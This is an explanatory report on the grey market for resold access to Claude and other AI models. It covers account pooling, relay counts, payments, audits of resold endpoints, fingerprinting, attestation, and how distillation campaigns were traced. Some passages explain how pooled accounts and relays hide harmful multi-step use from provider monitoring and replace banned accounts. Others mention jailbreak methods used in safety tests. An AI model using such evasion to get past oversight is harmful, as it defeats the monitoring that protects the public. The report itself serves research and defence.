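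A transfer station can also save money by substituting a cheaper model, which Zhang and colleagues found to be widespread among the 17 services they audited. Customers may also pay full price for more tokens. Programming assistants send much of the same background material with every request, and Anthropic charges far less for material it has recently processed for the same account. The customer loses that saving when the transfer station moves them to another account. If their bill triples as a result, a 90% discount becomes a 70% discount. Some sellers may move customers to raise their bills, but outsiders can't distinguish this from the normal rotation of accounts.

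The third source of profit is the customers' conversations, which the transfer station can copy as they pass through its server. Programming sessions are especially useful for training other models because they contain real engineering problems and show which solutions worked. Several developers have said publicly in China that cheap access only serves to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. Qian says the systematic sale of logs is unverified, but notes that collections of Claude's reasoning circulate online with no clear source.

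Anthropic has since provided stronger evidence that such a trade exists. It reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, and that these came from people using Claude through apps or routing services that logged their conversations. Anthropic has an interest in discouraging people from using resellers, and it gives no prices or volumes. The purchase makes it likely that some intermediaries sell logs, but the claim that logs are the main source of profit is still only an allegation. Stolen accounts and shared subscriptions may be cheap enough to explain the low prices, so the prices are not good evidence for that claim.

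### What Anthropic sees when customers share accounts

Suppose a transfer station with 600 customers spreads their requests across 40 accounts, a practice called account pooling. One customer's first request might go through account 3 and her second through account 27, while account 3 also carries other customers' requests. Anthropic sees 40 accounts, each with a history that mixes requests from several people.

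| Information | What the transfer station sees | What Anthropic sees |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The customer's | The transfer station's |
| Payment | The customer's WeChat or Alipay payment | The card or credit on the pooled account |
| Text of the request | All of it | All of it, if the request reaches Anthropic directly |
| Which requests came from one person | Yes, from the key it issued to her | No |

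The transfer station can keep good customer records, because sub2api includes user management and bills each customer separately, but Anthropic has no access to those records.

Pooling makes it harder to recognise harmful projects that take many steps. Qian points out that someone could split a dangerous question across several accounts so that each part looks innocent. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks that involve AI, warns that mixed traffic can hide malicious use. Some operators mix traffic deliberately. The legal and policy site Just Security describes one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that combined attempts to copy Claude with unrelated requests.

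Anthropic can still recognise some pooled accounts. One account with a randomly generated email address relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Its logins came through servers that a banned group of accounts had also used. One customer spent about an hour using Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic learned from the application that the work was for a state-associated laboratory. If the customer had asked only general questions about virology, the messages would probably have revealed much less.

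### Why suspending accounts leaves the market in place

When Anthropic suspends a pooled account, the transfer station sends its customers' requests through other accounts. The customers' keys still work, so they may not notice the suspension. If Anthropic suspends the whole pool, the transfer station can buy more accounts from a merchant, or its customers can move to a competitor. Just Security reports that after Anthropic banned accounts involved in copying campaigns, other accounts replaced them within hours.

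Even a coordinated effort to block access may achieve little. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The company banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform's customers still reached Claude through Anthropic's partners, using services that promised not to retain their prompts. Anthropic does not name the countries involved, but the operator's methods are the same as those Qian describes in China.

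When a transfer station's accounts are suspended, it mostly just has to buy new ones and accept some interrupted service. Suspensions had apparently not made accounts scarce by October 2026, when The Information was still reporting prices of about a tenth of the official rate. Scarcity should have pushed prices towards that rate. This is only rough evidence, because some of the cheap answers may not have come from Claude.

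Anthropic says it now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning the accounts one at a time. That should work better against a large company, which can't easily change its identity, than against hundreds of small sellers. Team Cymru has given AI companies the network addresses of the relays it found. Blocking those addresses would disrupt the relays, but their owners can rent new servers.

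### How many relays there are

The best count of relay servers comes from Team Cymru's research in September 2026. The researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and their total later grew to more than 80,000. Markovic's article on the research gives both counts, about 10,800 in its summary and 80,000 in its headline. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) uses only the first.

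The second total is more than seven times the first, but the market may not have grown that much. The researchers may have found many relays that already existed, and Markovic does not separate those from new ones. The first count is more useful for understanding the market because its period is clear and Team Cymru published details of what it found.

Neither figure is a count of transfer stations, because one business may run many servers and some servers may not be involved in unauthorised resale. Cimpanu notes that companies also use relay software legitimately, for example to save money by storing repeated answers. He reports that Team Cymru examined a sample of 100 servers and found them relaying traffic, mostly from China, to Western AI services.

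The first count may also have missed many relays. All but 58 of the 10,867 ran sub2api or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service, but Lenhard found that resellers mostly used one-api and new-api. Either the market changed quickly after his investigation in July, or Team Cymru's method was much better at finding some programs than others.

The relay servers were spread across 457 hosting networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. If any one company shut down the relays it hosted, most of the relays would keep running.

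Team Cymru also measured traffic to 304 relays, mostly hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong sent them about 14 terabytes and received more than 7 terabytes. That is about 13 addresses per relay if each address used only one relay, but an address could belong to one person, an office or another reseller. Nobody knows whether these relays are typical, so scaling their traffic up to 80,000 relays would not give a reliable estimate of the whole market.

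Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic's API, 58 times as much as they received. Markovic reports that this could be consistent with large-scale automated use, but the researchers could not read the requests. Ordinary programming would also produce a high ratio, because a coding assistant may send thousands of lines of code and get back a correction of a few lines.

Other measures of size are less precise. Culpium's *AI Flash Boys, Pulling Wool, and China's Fight to Catch the US* refers to hundreds of providers. Qian suggests that unauthorised Chinese use may help explain why Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Singapore also has many technology companies with good reasons to use Claude, so its ranking alone is weak evidence. However, Anthropic later found a pool of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most appearing to be in Singapore and Japan. There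 is no good estimate of how many people buy resold access or how much they spend.

### What payments reveal

Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, surveyed 100 resale services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar. Its *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) also reports that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rise above normal in the days after American companies release new models.

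Chainalysis acknowledges that its data can't confirm what caused these increases. It presents the market mainly as a way for Chinese companies to copy American models, but ordinary programmers trying each new model as soon as it came out would produce the same pattern. Chainalysis sells tracing tools to police forces and banks, so it benefits if they see cryptocurrency as central to the problem. Its survey suggests that most services don't accept cryptocurrency, and even those that do may receive most of their money through WeChat and Alipay.

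*中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the research, explains that cryptocurrency payments often pass through custodial services or outside processors, which makes it harder to connect the buyer to the seller. But the transactions remain on a public ledger, which investigators can use to find wallets that many sellers or customers have in common. To attach a name to a wallet, they would usually need information from a company that knows its owner.

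Cryptocurrency can also help a transfer station pay for its accounts. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Economist into payment cards linked to cryptocurrency wallets. Some issuers asked for no proof of identity or did not check it properly, and a few advertised this. Resellers' customers in China were among the people using such cards to reach Claude and ChatGPT. An AI company paid with one of these cards sees a working Visa or Mastercard but may learn very little about who is using it.

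Some card issuers limit payments to certain companies. If more of them limited payments to AI companies, pooled accounts could become harder to fund. Card issuers would be easier to supervise than transfer stations because there are probably far fewer of them. However, these limits would not affect accounts that resellers fund with stolen cards or obtain without paying.

### Ordinary customers and the people harmed

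Most customers seem to have ordinary reasons for using transfer stations. Qian describes professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists who want better AI models at affordable prices. Her profiles come from informal conversations, so they don't measure each group's share of customers. Anthropic's findings provide some indirect support. In 30 days of activity associated with state institutions in countries it considers adversarial, the company found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Students and hobbyists would presumably have even fewer projects of concern.

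These customers risk paying for Claude and getting another model, and they give their code, company documents and personal details to a business they know little about. Some Chinese developers warn that sellers could use this information for fraud or blackmail, though Qian gives no confirmed cases. Customers who are cheated also have few places to complain, because the service was unauthorised.

The market also harms people who never use it. Cardholders and companies can be charged for access that somebody else used. Anthropic describes an app studio in China that relied on resellers for Claude access and ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, the profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio had told these people they were talking to humans. Resellers helped the studio get around Anthropic's restrictions and replace accounts, though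 they did not create the scheme.

Anthropic's use of photo ID and live selfies has created demand for people who will complete these checks for accounts that others will use. According to Qian, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit them. This claim comes from informal conversations and desk research, and there is no estimate of how many people are involved. There is better evidence of a similar trade around Worldcoin, which scans people's eyes to confirm that each account belongs to a different human. Sellers collected iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each.

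A person who agrees to one identity check may not realise that a buyer can reuse their face and document. Qian warns that buyers could use them to open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes, leaving the original person to deal with the legal consequences. That person also can't replace their face as they could a stolen card. Qian does not trace any of these crimes to a Claude account, but the risk is plausible because the information used to verify an account is also useful for committing them.

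## Whether resold endpoints serve the model they name

A transfer station's customers have only the seller's word that they are getting Claude or GPT, much as advertisers once had only a seller's word that their ads would run on the Financial Times's website. Zhang and colleagues carried out the fullest public check of such claims, the CISPA audit, between September and December 2025. They found large differences between resold and official models, but only some suggest that the reseller served a different model.

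### How published code led to 17 services

Zhang and colleagues looked for shadow APIs in the code that accompanies research papers. A program that uses OpenAI's API normally contains OpenAI's web address. If a program requests an official OpenAI model but uses someone else's address, it is probably going through an intermediary.

The researchers started with papers accepted in 2024 at two large AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs, noted any new shadow APIs in the code they found, and repeated the search until they found no more.

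The search found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Because the search followed known addresses, the count of 187 is weak evidence of how common the practice is. The 21 out of 92, or 23%, is a better estimate for the two conferences. An address in published code also doesn't prove that the paper's results came through it.

Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, according to the audit. The researchers attribute one of these 15 to a laboratory at a Chinese university, so "individual" may sometimes mean only that payments go to a personal account. Four of the 17 services had shut down before the researchers finished the paper.

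The researchers tested three services in depth, which they call A, E and H. All three were popular and open to the public, and they sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Individuals ran A and E, and a registered company ran H. Service E had more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its products distilled, degraded or reverse-engineered, so the researchers bought only those labelled official.

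The test covered 24 endpoints, eight models from each of three services. None was a Claude model, and none of the services sold at the very low prices common among transfer stations. For OpenAI's and Google's models, E charged about 70% of the official price and H charged 9% above it. The results may therefore not apply to the cheapest sellers.

### Medical and safety scores

The researchers sent the same questions to the official and resold versions and averaged three runs. The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a test of legal reasoning, its score was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers.

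The resold versions of the other two models in the medical test scored much closer to the official ones. In the first run, GPT-5-mini's resold scores were all within 1.5 points of the official score, and DeepSeek-Chat's were within 3.5 points.

Model substitution probably doesn't explain the Gemini result, because a fingerprint test matched all three resold versions to the real Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest the resellers saved money by limiting the reasoning the model does before it answers. That may be part of the explanation, but DeepSeek-Chat scored about 73% on the same benchmark without any such reasoning. The three resellers' nearly identical scores suggest a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a setting that all three handled badly.

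To compare safety, the researchers used four known methods of getting models to answer harmful requests. Another model scored the answers, giving higher scores to more harmful ones. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 against FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its text, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. But GPT-5-mini scored higher through service A (0.04) than officially (0.02) against an attack that encodes the request.

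The Gemini difference is much better evidence than the GPT-5-mini difference that a reseller can distort safety research. GPT-5-mini's score doubled, but the test had only 100 requests, so two more harmful answers would account for the change.

### How fingerprinting works

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it, because a reseller can add a hidden instruction telling it to give a different name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models, and all three became much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

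Fingerprinting uses patterns in a model's answers that are harder to disguise. Zhang and colleagues used a tool called LLMmap, which works like this:

1. The researchers put a fixed set of questions to known models, 60 in this case.
2. The software converts each model's answers into a list of numbers, which serves as its fingerprint.
3. The researchers put the same questions to the resold endpoint, and the software measures how far its fingerprint is from each of the 60.
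4. The nearest known model is the match. If it differs from the model the reseller named, the endpoint fails.

A newer test gives a probability instead of a nearest match. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Each model tends to favour some options over others. The researchers ask five such questions 1,000 times each through the official API and 50 times each through the reseller. The results for one question might look like this, with invented numbers:

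| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official API, 1,000 answers | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Reseller, 50 answers | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Reseller, expected if both have the same preferences | 34.3 | 10.5 | 5.2 |

The expected numbers come from adding the two sets of answers together and applying the combined proportions to the reseller's 50. The test then measures the total gap, counting both the official and the resold answers:

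χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

Here the total is about 19.9. If the two endpoints had the same preferences, a total at least this large would occur by chance about once in 20,000 tests. This probability is the p-value for this question.

The test combines the five questions by averaging tan[π(½ − p)], where p is each question's p-value. A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing, while one near zero adds a very large number. A clear difference between the endpoints on one question can therefore outweigh four questions on which they look the same.

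Miao and colleagues report detailed results for four models. With 250 requests to the suspect endpoint, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each model and cost less than five cents.

### Why a match is not proof

In the CISPA audit, 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, failed the LLMmap test. Another three, or 12.5%, matched the right model but were more than 1.25 times as far from its fingerprint as the official API was. The 11 failures include several different kinds of mismatch:

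| Nearest match | Endpoints | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B at A and E; GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-Chat matched Gemma-2-9B at H |
| Another DeepSeek version or mode | 3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat at A and H; DeepSeek-Chat matched DeepSeek-V3-0324 at A |
| A more expensive model from the same company | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash matched 2.5 Flash at A and E; GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o at A; GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 at H |

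The first group looks most like fraud. The last group is harder to explain, since a reseller would normally lose money by supplying a more expensive model. Service A charged seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could have profited from that swap. The other three cases may be errors in the test, or the resellers may have had unusually cheap access to the more expensive model.

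Even the matches with small models are uncertain, because LLMmap always returns the nearest model in its collection, however far away it is. The supposed GPT-5 endpoints at A and E were 21 and 24 units from GLM-4-9B's fingerprint, whereas the official GPT-5 was only 13 units from its own. Those endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which is implausible for a model as small as GLM-4-9B. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, scored 3% on that test.

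Both endpoints also differed from the official GPT-5 on a second test, which compares the overall distribution of answers. The resellers may have been mixing GPT-5 with another model, but the fingerprint alone is not enough to conclude that the other model was GLM-4-9B. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it.

The 45.83% figure depends heavily on how often LLMmap wrongly flags honest endpoints. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three honest and three dishonest endpoints that they had set up themselves, and found a false-positive rate of 3%. But in the trials that Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *KBF*, LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, and 19 of 30 when they varied settings such as the hidden instructions.

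Fang and colleagues developed a rival test and may have set LLMmap up differently, but they tried LLMmap on more models and under more conditions. If all 24 endpoints in the CISPA audit had served the models they named, a 3% error rate would have produced about one false alarm, while the error rates Fang and colleagues found would have produced between 7 and 15. The 11 failures are therefore good reasons to investigate those endpoints, but not a reliable count of fake models.

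Honest services also differ from one another, so a more sensitive test would not solve this problem. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and could tell the providers apart in 14 of them. The differences came from the providers' software and from quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A customer might object to undisclosed quantization, but that differs from selling one company's model under another's name.

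### Claude, price and billing

Fang and colleagues tested Claude, which the CISPA audit did not cover. They use questions about obscure numerical facts that the official model answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. Changes in settings affect these answers less, and the test raised no false alarms in 30 trials, compared with 19 for LLMmap in the same trials.

Researchers flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. Six of the seven claimed to serve Claude, and none of the six GPT-5.4 endpoints failed. The official Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted its own earlier answers on 4.3% of the questions, while one platform's version contradicted them on 47.9%. The researchers can't say what caused the failures, but a difference that large is hard to explain by ordinary settings.

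Paying more may give customers some protection. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, but they had only 24 endpoints from three services. Fang and colleagues made a more useful comparison, using seven platforms that each sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version on one.

An accurate bill is much weaker evidence that a service supplies the model it names. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial services in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, using software trained to recognise each model's answers. The software recognised 97% of answers from the official GPT-5. It recognised at least 89% from five of the nine services that offered GPT-5, but only 13% from the lowest-scoring one. That service also had the lowest score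 for GPT-4o, yet its GPT-4o bill exactly matched its published prices and reported usage. Another service charged 63% more than it should have.

### Why a clean test does not cover later answers

A reseller can serve the real model during a test and change suppliers afterward, or use the real model for some requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that used a quantized model for 20% of its answers, and found that a statistical test detected the substitution no more often than chance. The test by Fang and colleagues does better, but in simulations it caught the reseller 95% of the time only when the substitute handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models.

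Resellers may also recognise the test. Few ordinary customers ask for a random colour 50 times, so a dishonest reseller could send those requests to the real model and everything else to a substitute. This makes it hard to trust the "model verification passed" badges that Zhang and colleagues found on some resellers' pricing pages. Testers can make their questions harder to single out by making them look like normal use and changing them regularly, but a pass is still evidence only about the answers in the test.

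### How hardware can attest to a model

The computer that runs a model can give much stronger evidence of what it is running. Some recent processors and graphics chips can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. Cai and colleagues describe how a company could use one to serve an AI model:

1. The hardware calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software that starts in the protected area.
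2. That software calculates a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and checks it against the expected value.
3. The software creates an encryption key for communicating with users. The hardware signs a report on what is running, and anyone can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The user checks the report and connects directly to the software in the protected area, so that nobody on the way can change the request or the answer.

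This process, called attestation, could cover every answer, including those that nobody thinks to test, but it needs cooperation from whoever owns and runs the model. The company has to publish its serving software so that outsiders can check what it does. The weights can stay secret, but users need to know their correct hash. Anyone can calculate the hash for an open model, but only OpenAI could supply it for GPT-5. Cai and colleagues propose that each closed model's name should always refer to the same hash. That would reveal a later change, though users would still have to trust OpenAI that the original weights were GPT-5's.

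Resale also complicates attestation because a relay doesn't run the model. The report would have to come from the company that does, and the connection would have to stay encrypted from the user to that company's protected area. If the relay decrypted the request on its own server, it could show the customer a genuine report and still get the answer from somewhere else. A transfer station could no longer log its customers' conversations if the connection were encrypted this way, so attestation is more practical for authorised aggregators and cloud platforms.

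It might also have missed the problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reseller could use the right weights but limit the model's reasoning without being detected, unless the user could also check the reasoning settings.

The loss of speed is usually small. Cai and colleagues measured a 3% drop in output on an Nvidia H100 chip handling 64 requests at once, and a 15% drop with a single request. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a loss of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip. For Nvidia's newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software but 30% to 40% with standard software. Attestation itself seems to add little, since *EnclaveX* (2026) reports no slowdown beyond that caused by the protected area.

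These tests used open models, so they don't measure the cost of converting a service the size of OpenAI's. But with losses this small, the main obstacle is probably persuading companies to adopt the system.

### Research that names a model it may not have used

If a paper reports how often GPT-5 gives harmful answers, readers will assume that the researchers tested GPT-5. They can't judge whether that's true if the researchers used a reseller and didn't say so. For example, someone who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash through one of the audited services could have reported that it resisted FlipAttack much better than the official model does.

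Nobody has shown that any of the 187 papers reached a wrong conclusion. Zhang and colleagues chose not to repeat the papers' experiments, partly to keep the authors anonymous. They have been contacting authors privately rather than publishing the titles, because most of the papers appeared before these risks were publicly known. This is fair to the authors, but readers can't tell which results to doubt. The papers linked to the most popular service have more than 5,900 citations.

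Repeating the experiments would not be very expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate $50 to $500 per paper for official API access, plus about $2,000 for a week of a researcher's time. Authors in countries without official access could ask colleagues elsewhere to run the tests.

Zhang and colleagues recommend official access for new work wherever possible. Researchers who have to use a reseller should publish its address, the claimed model version and the dates of use. They should also test the endpoint before the study and throughout data collection.

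Some of the proposed thresholds need more work. One of them would reject an endpoint if the standard deviation of its response times exceeded 15% of the average. Lin and colleagues measured 35% to 67% for GPT-4o on OpenAI's own API, so the official service would probably fail this test.

The most useful recommendation may be for studies to publish the raw answers they collect. Fingerprinting methods are improving quickly, and other researchers could use later methods to check which model a study actually tested, even after the reseller had shut down.

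## Tracing copying campaigns and stolen keys through proxies

Intermediaries make users hard to identify, but investigators have sometimes traced requests back through them. Anthropic has named Chinese developers that it says ran large campaigns to copy Claude, and Microsoft has named people it accuses of using stolen API keys to resell access to AI models. Account names didn't help either company much, because most of the accounts in Anthropic's case were fake and those in Microsoft's belonged to innocent customers.

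### How Anthropic linked 24,000 accounts to three developers

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids other developers to do it with Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

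That averages only about 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a coding assistant could easily reach. Many of the accounts would therefore have looked ordinary until Anthropic connected them. Its evidence is somewhat different for each developer:

| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence specific to that developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Coordinated timing, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
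| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Shared payments and coordinated timing suggest that one operator controls a group of accounts, but that operator could be a transfer station with many customers. Request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text, seems to have tied the accounts to particular companies. Anthropic does not publish this metadata or say which details matched. Someone could have forged the metadata, though a reseller would have little reason to impersonate a senior Moonshot employee.

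The content of the requests helped show their purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest somebody is collecting training data. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against set criteria, both of which are useful for training another model.

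Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly, so a quick switch alone is weak evidence of copying.

### Shared proxies and unwitting users

In September 2026, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. That was about nine times the total in the February disclosure. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

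Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Developers can evidently use the same proxy service without working together, so a shared server is not enough to attribute a request to one of them. The content of the requests can sometimes settle the matter. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to monitor training runs, which is much better evidence of purpose than a repetitive prompt.

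Correctly tracing a request to a company may not identify the person who wrote it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers was an engineer at a large state-owned company, whose requests exposed internal code and working passwords. The engineer had no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive them.

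Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company to collect other people's exchanges with American models. Part of its evidence is that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. This is weak evidence that the service was meant to collect exchanges, because any reseller in China has a commercial reason to focus on models its customers can't buy directly.

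### Evidence that no single company has

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, divides the available evidence into prompts, identity, network and behaviour. A company that serves a model directly can see all four for its own customers. Once an intermediary is involved, however, some of the evidence is in another company's records:

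| Evidence | What it can show | What another company may know |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and volume | Accounts are acting together | Whether the same campaign is using other providers |
| Payment | Accounts have a common source of money | The name of the cardholder or the reseller's customer |
| Network addresses and servers | Accounts use the same infrastructure | Who connected to the relay |
| Content | What the requests are for | The text of requests sent through a cloud platform |

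If a developer copying a model splits its requests evenly among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's cloud, each company sees only a third of the campaign. CNAS notes that legal constraints and privacy promises limit what the companies can tell one another. Cloud companies also have less reason than model developers to look for copying, since they earn money from usage and don't depend on any one model staying ahead.

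In some of the February cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and supported Anthropic's attribution. Anthropic does not name those companies or say which cases they helped with. It says it now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Network addresses and repeated prompt templates are probably the easiest indicators to compare, because companies can share them without handing over their customers' full conversations. End-user identifiers would be much less useful, because they don't match across services.

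### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They do not accuse the government of ordering the campaigns.

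According to the advisory, the companies use several routes:

- the model developers' own APIs
- cloud platforms
- aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user
- transfer stations
- premium subscriptions that the companies buy in bulk and share among their programmers

If an American provider blocks one route, the software switches to another. OpenRouter scrambles end-user identifiers for everyone, so an aggregator that obscures user information is not necessarily helping to hide a campaign.

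The tactics in the advisory also include automatically cleaning metadata from requests, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. If the accused developers do this well, they will remove the evidence that seems to have mattered most in Anthropic's February investigation. Investigators would then depend more on payments, timing, content and other companies' records.

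The agencies recommend correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Their warning signs, as summarised by CyberInsider, include new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, automated activity around the clock, and one account in use from many network addresses. These signs help companies find shared accounts, but a transfer station serving only students and hobbyists could produce all of them. To conclude that someone was copying a model, a company would also need to examine the requests.

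### Denials and doubts about the evidence

None of the three developers had answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. In April, the Chinese embassy called similar claims in a White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and said China's progress came from self-reliance. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

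Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the ministry had not disputed the specific allegations and, as far as was publicly known, neither had any of the companies. Their silence is not an admission, since a company may have legal or political reasons to say nothing. But it means that nobody with inside knowledge has publicly tested Anthropic's attributions.

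Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these developers and used its February disclosure to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Its claim about DeepSeek has some separate support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs.

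At least some of the agencies' evidence probably came from the AI companies themselves, so the advisory is not fully independent of them. CyberInsider's summary of the advisory includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had reported seven months earlier.

Some of its details also don't fit together. The advisory states that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, well after R1's release early that year. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the claims about specific models,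 though they don't disprove the main accusation.

It is also unclear how much the copying helped. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even a share of this would be far larger than one of the main datasets used to train R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than that dataset. DeepSeek may have collected much more without Anthropic noticing, or from other companies' models.

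Some critics object to the accusation for a different reason. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that distillation is common in the industry and that American AI companies face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission. These points are relevant to what the rules should be, but they don't help identify who sent the requests.

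### How Microsoft distinguished developers, sellers and users

Microsoft's case began in late July 2024, when the company found that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), users typed their requests into a program called de3u, which sent them to a relay. The requests reached Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with stolen keys attached, so they appeared to come from legitimate customers. The relay then returned the images to the users.

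In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company considered essential to the operation, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made images with them.

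The complaint distinguishes these people mainly by what they controlled and what they did:

| Role | Evidence in the complaint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Control of the software's source code | "cg-dot", in Hong Kong, whose alias is part of a code repository's address |
| Seller | Access to relay domains and stolen keys | "Drago", in the United Kingdom |
| User | Use of the service to reach Azure | "dazz", whom Microsoft accuses of making intimate images of celebrities without their consent |

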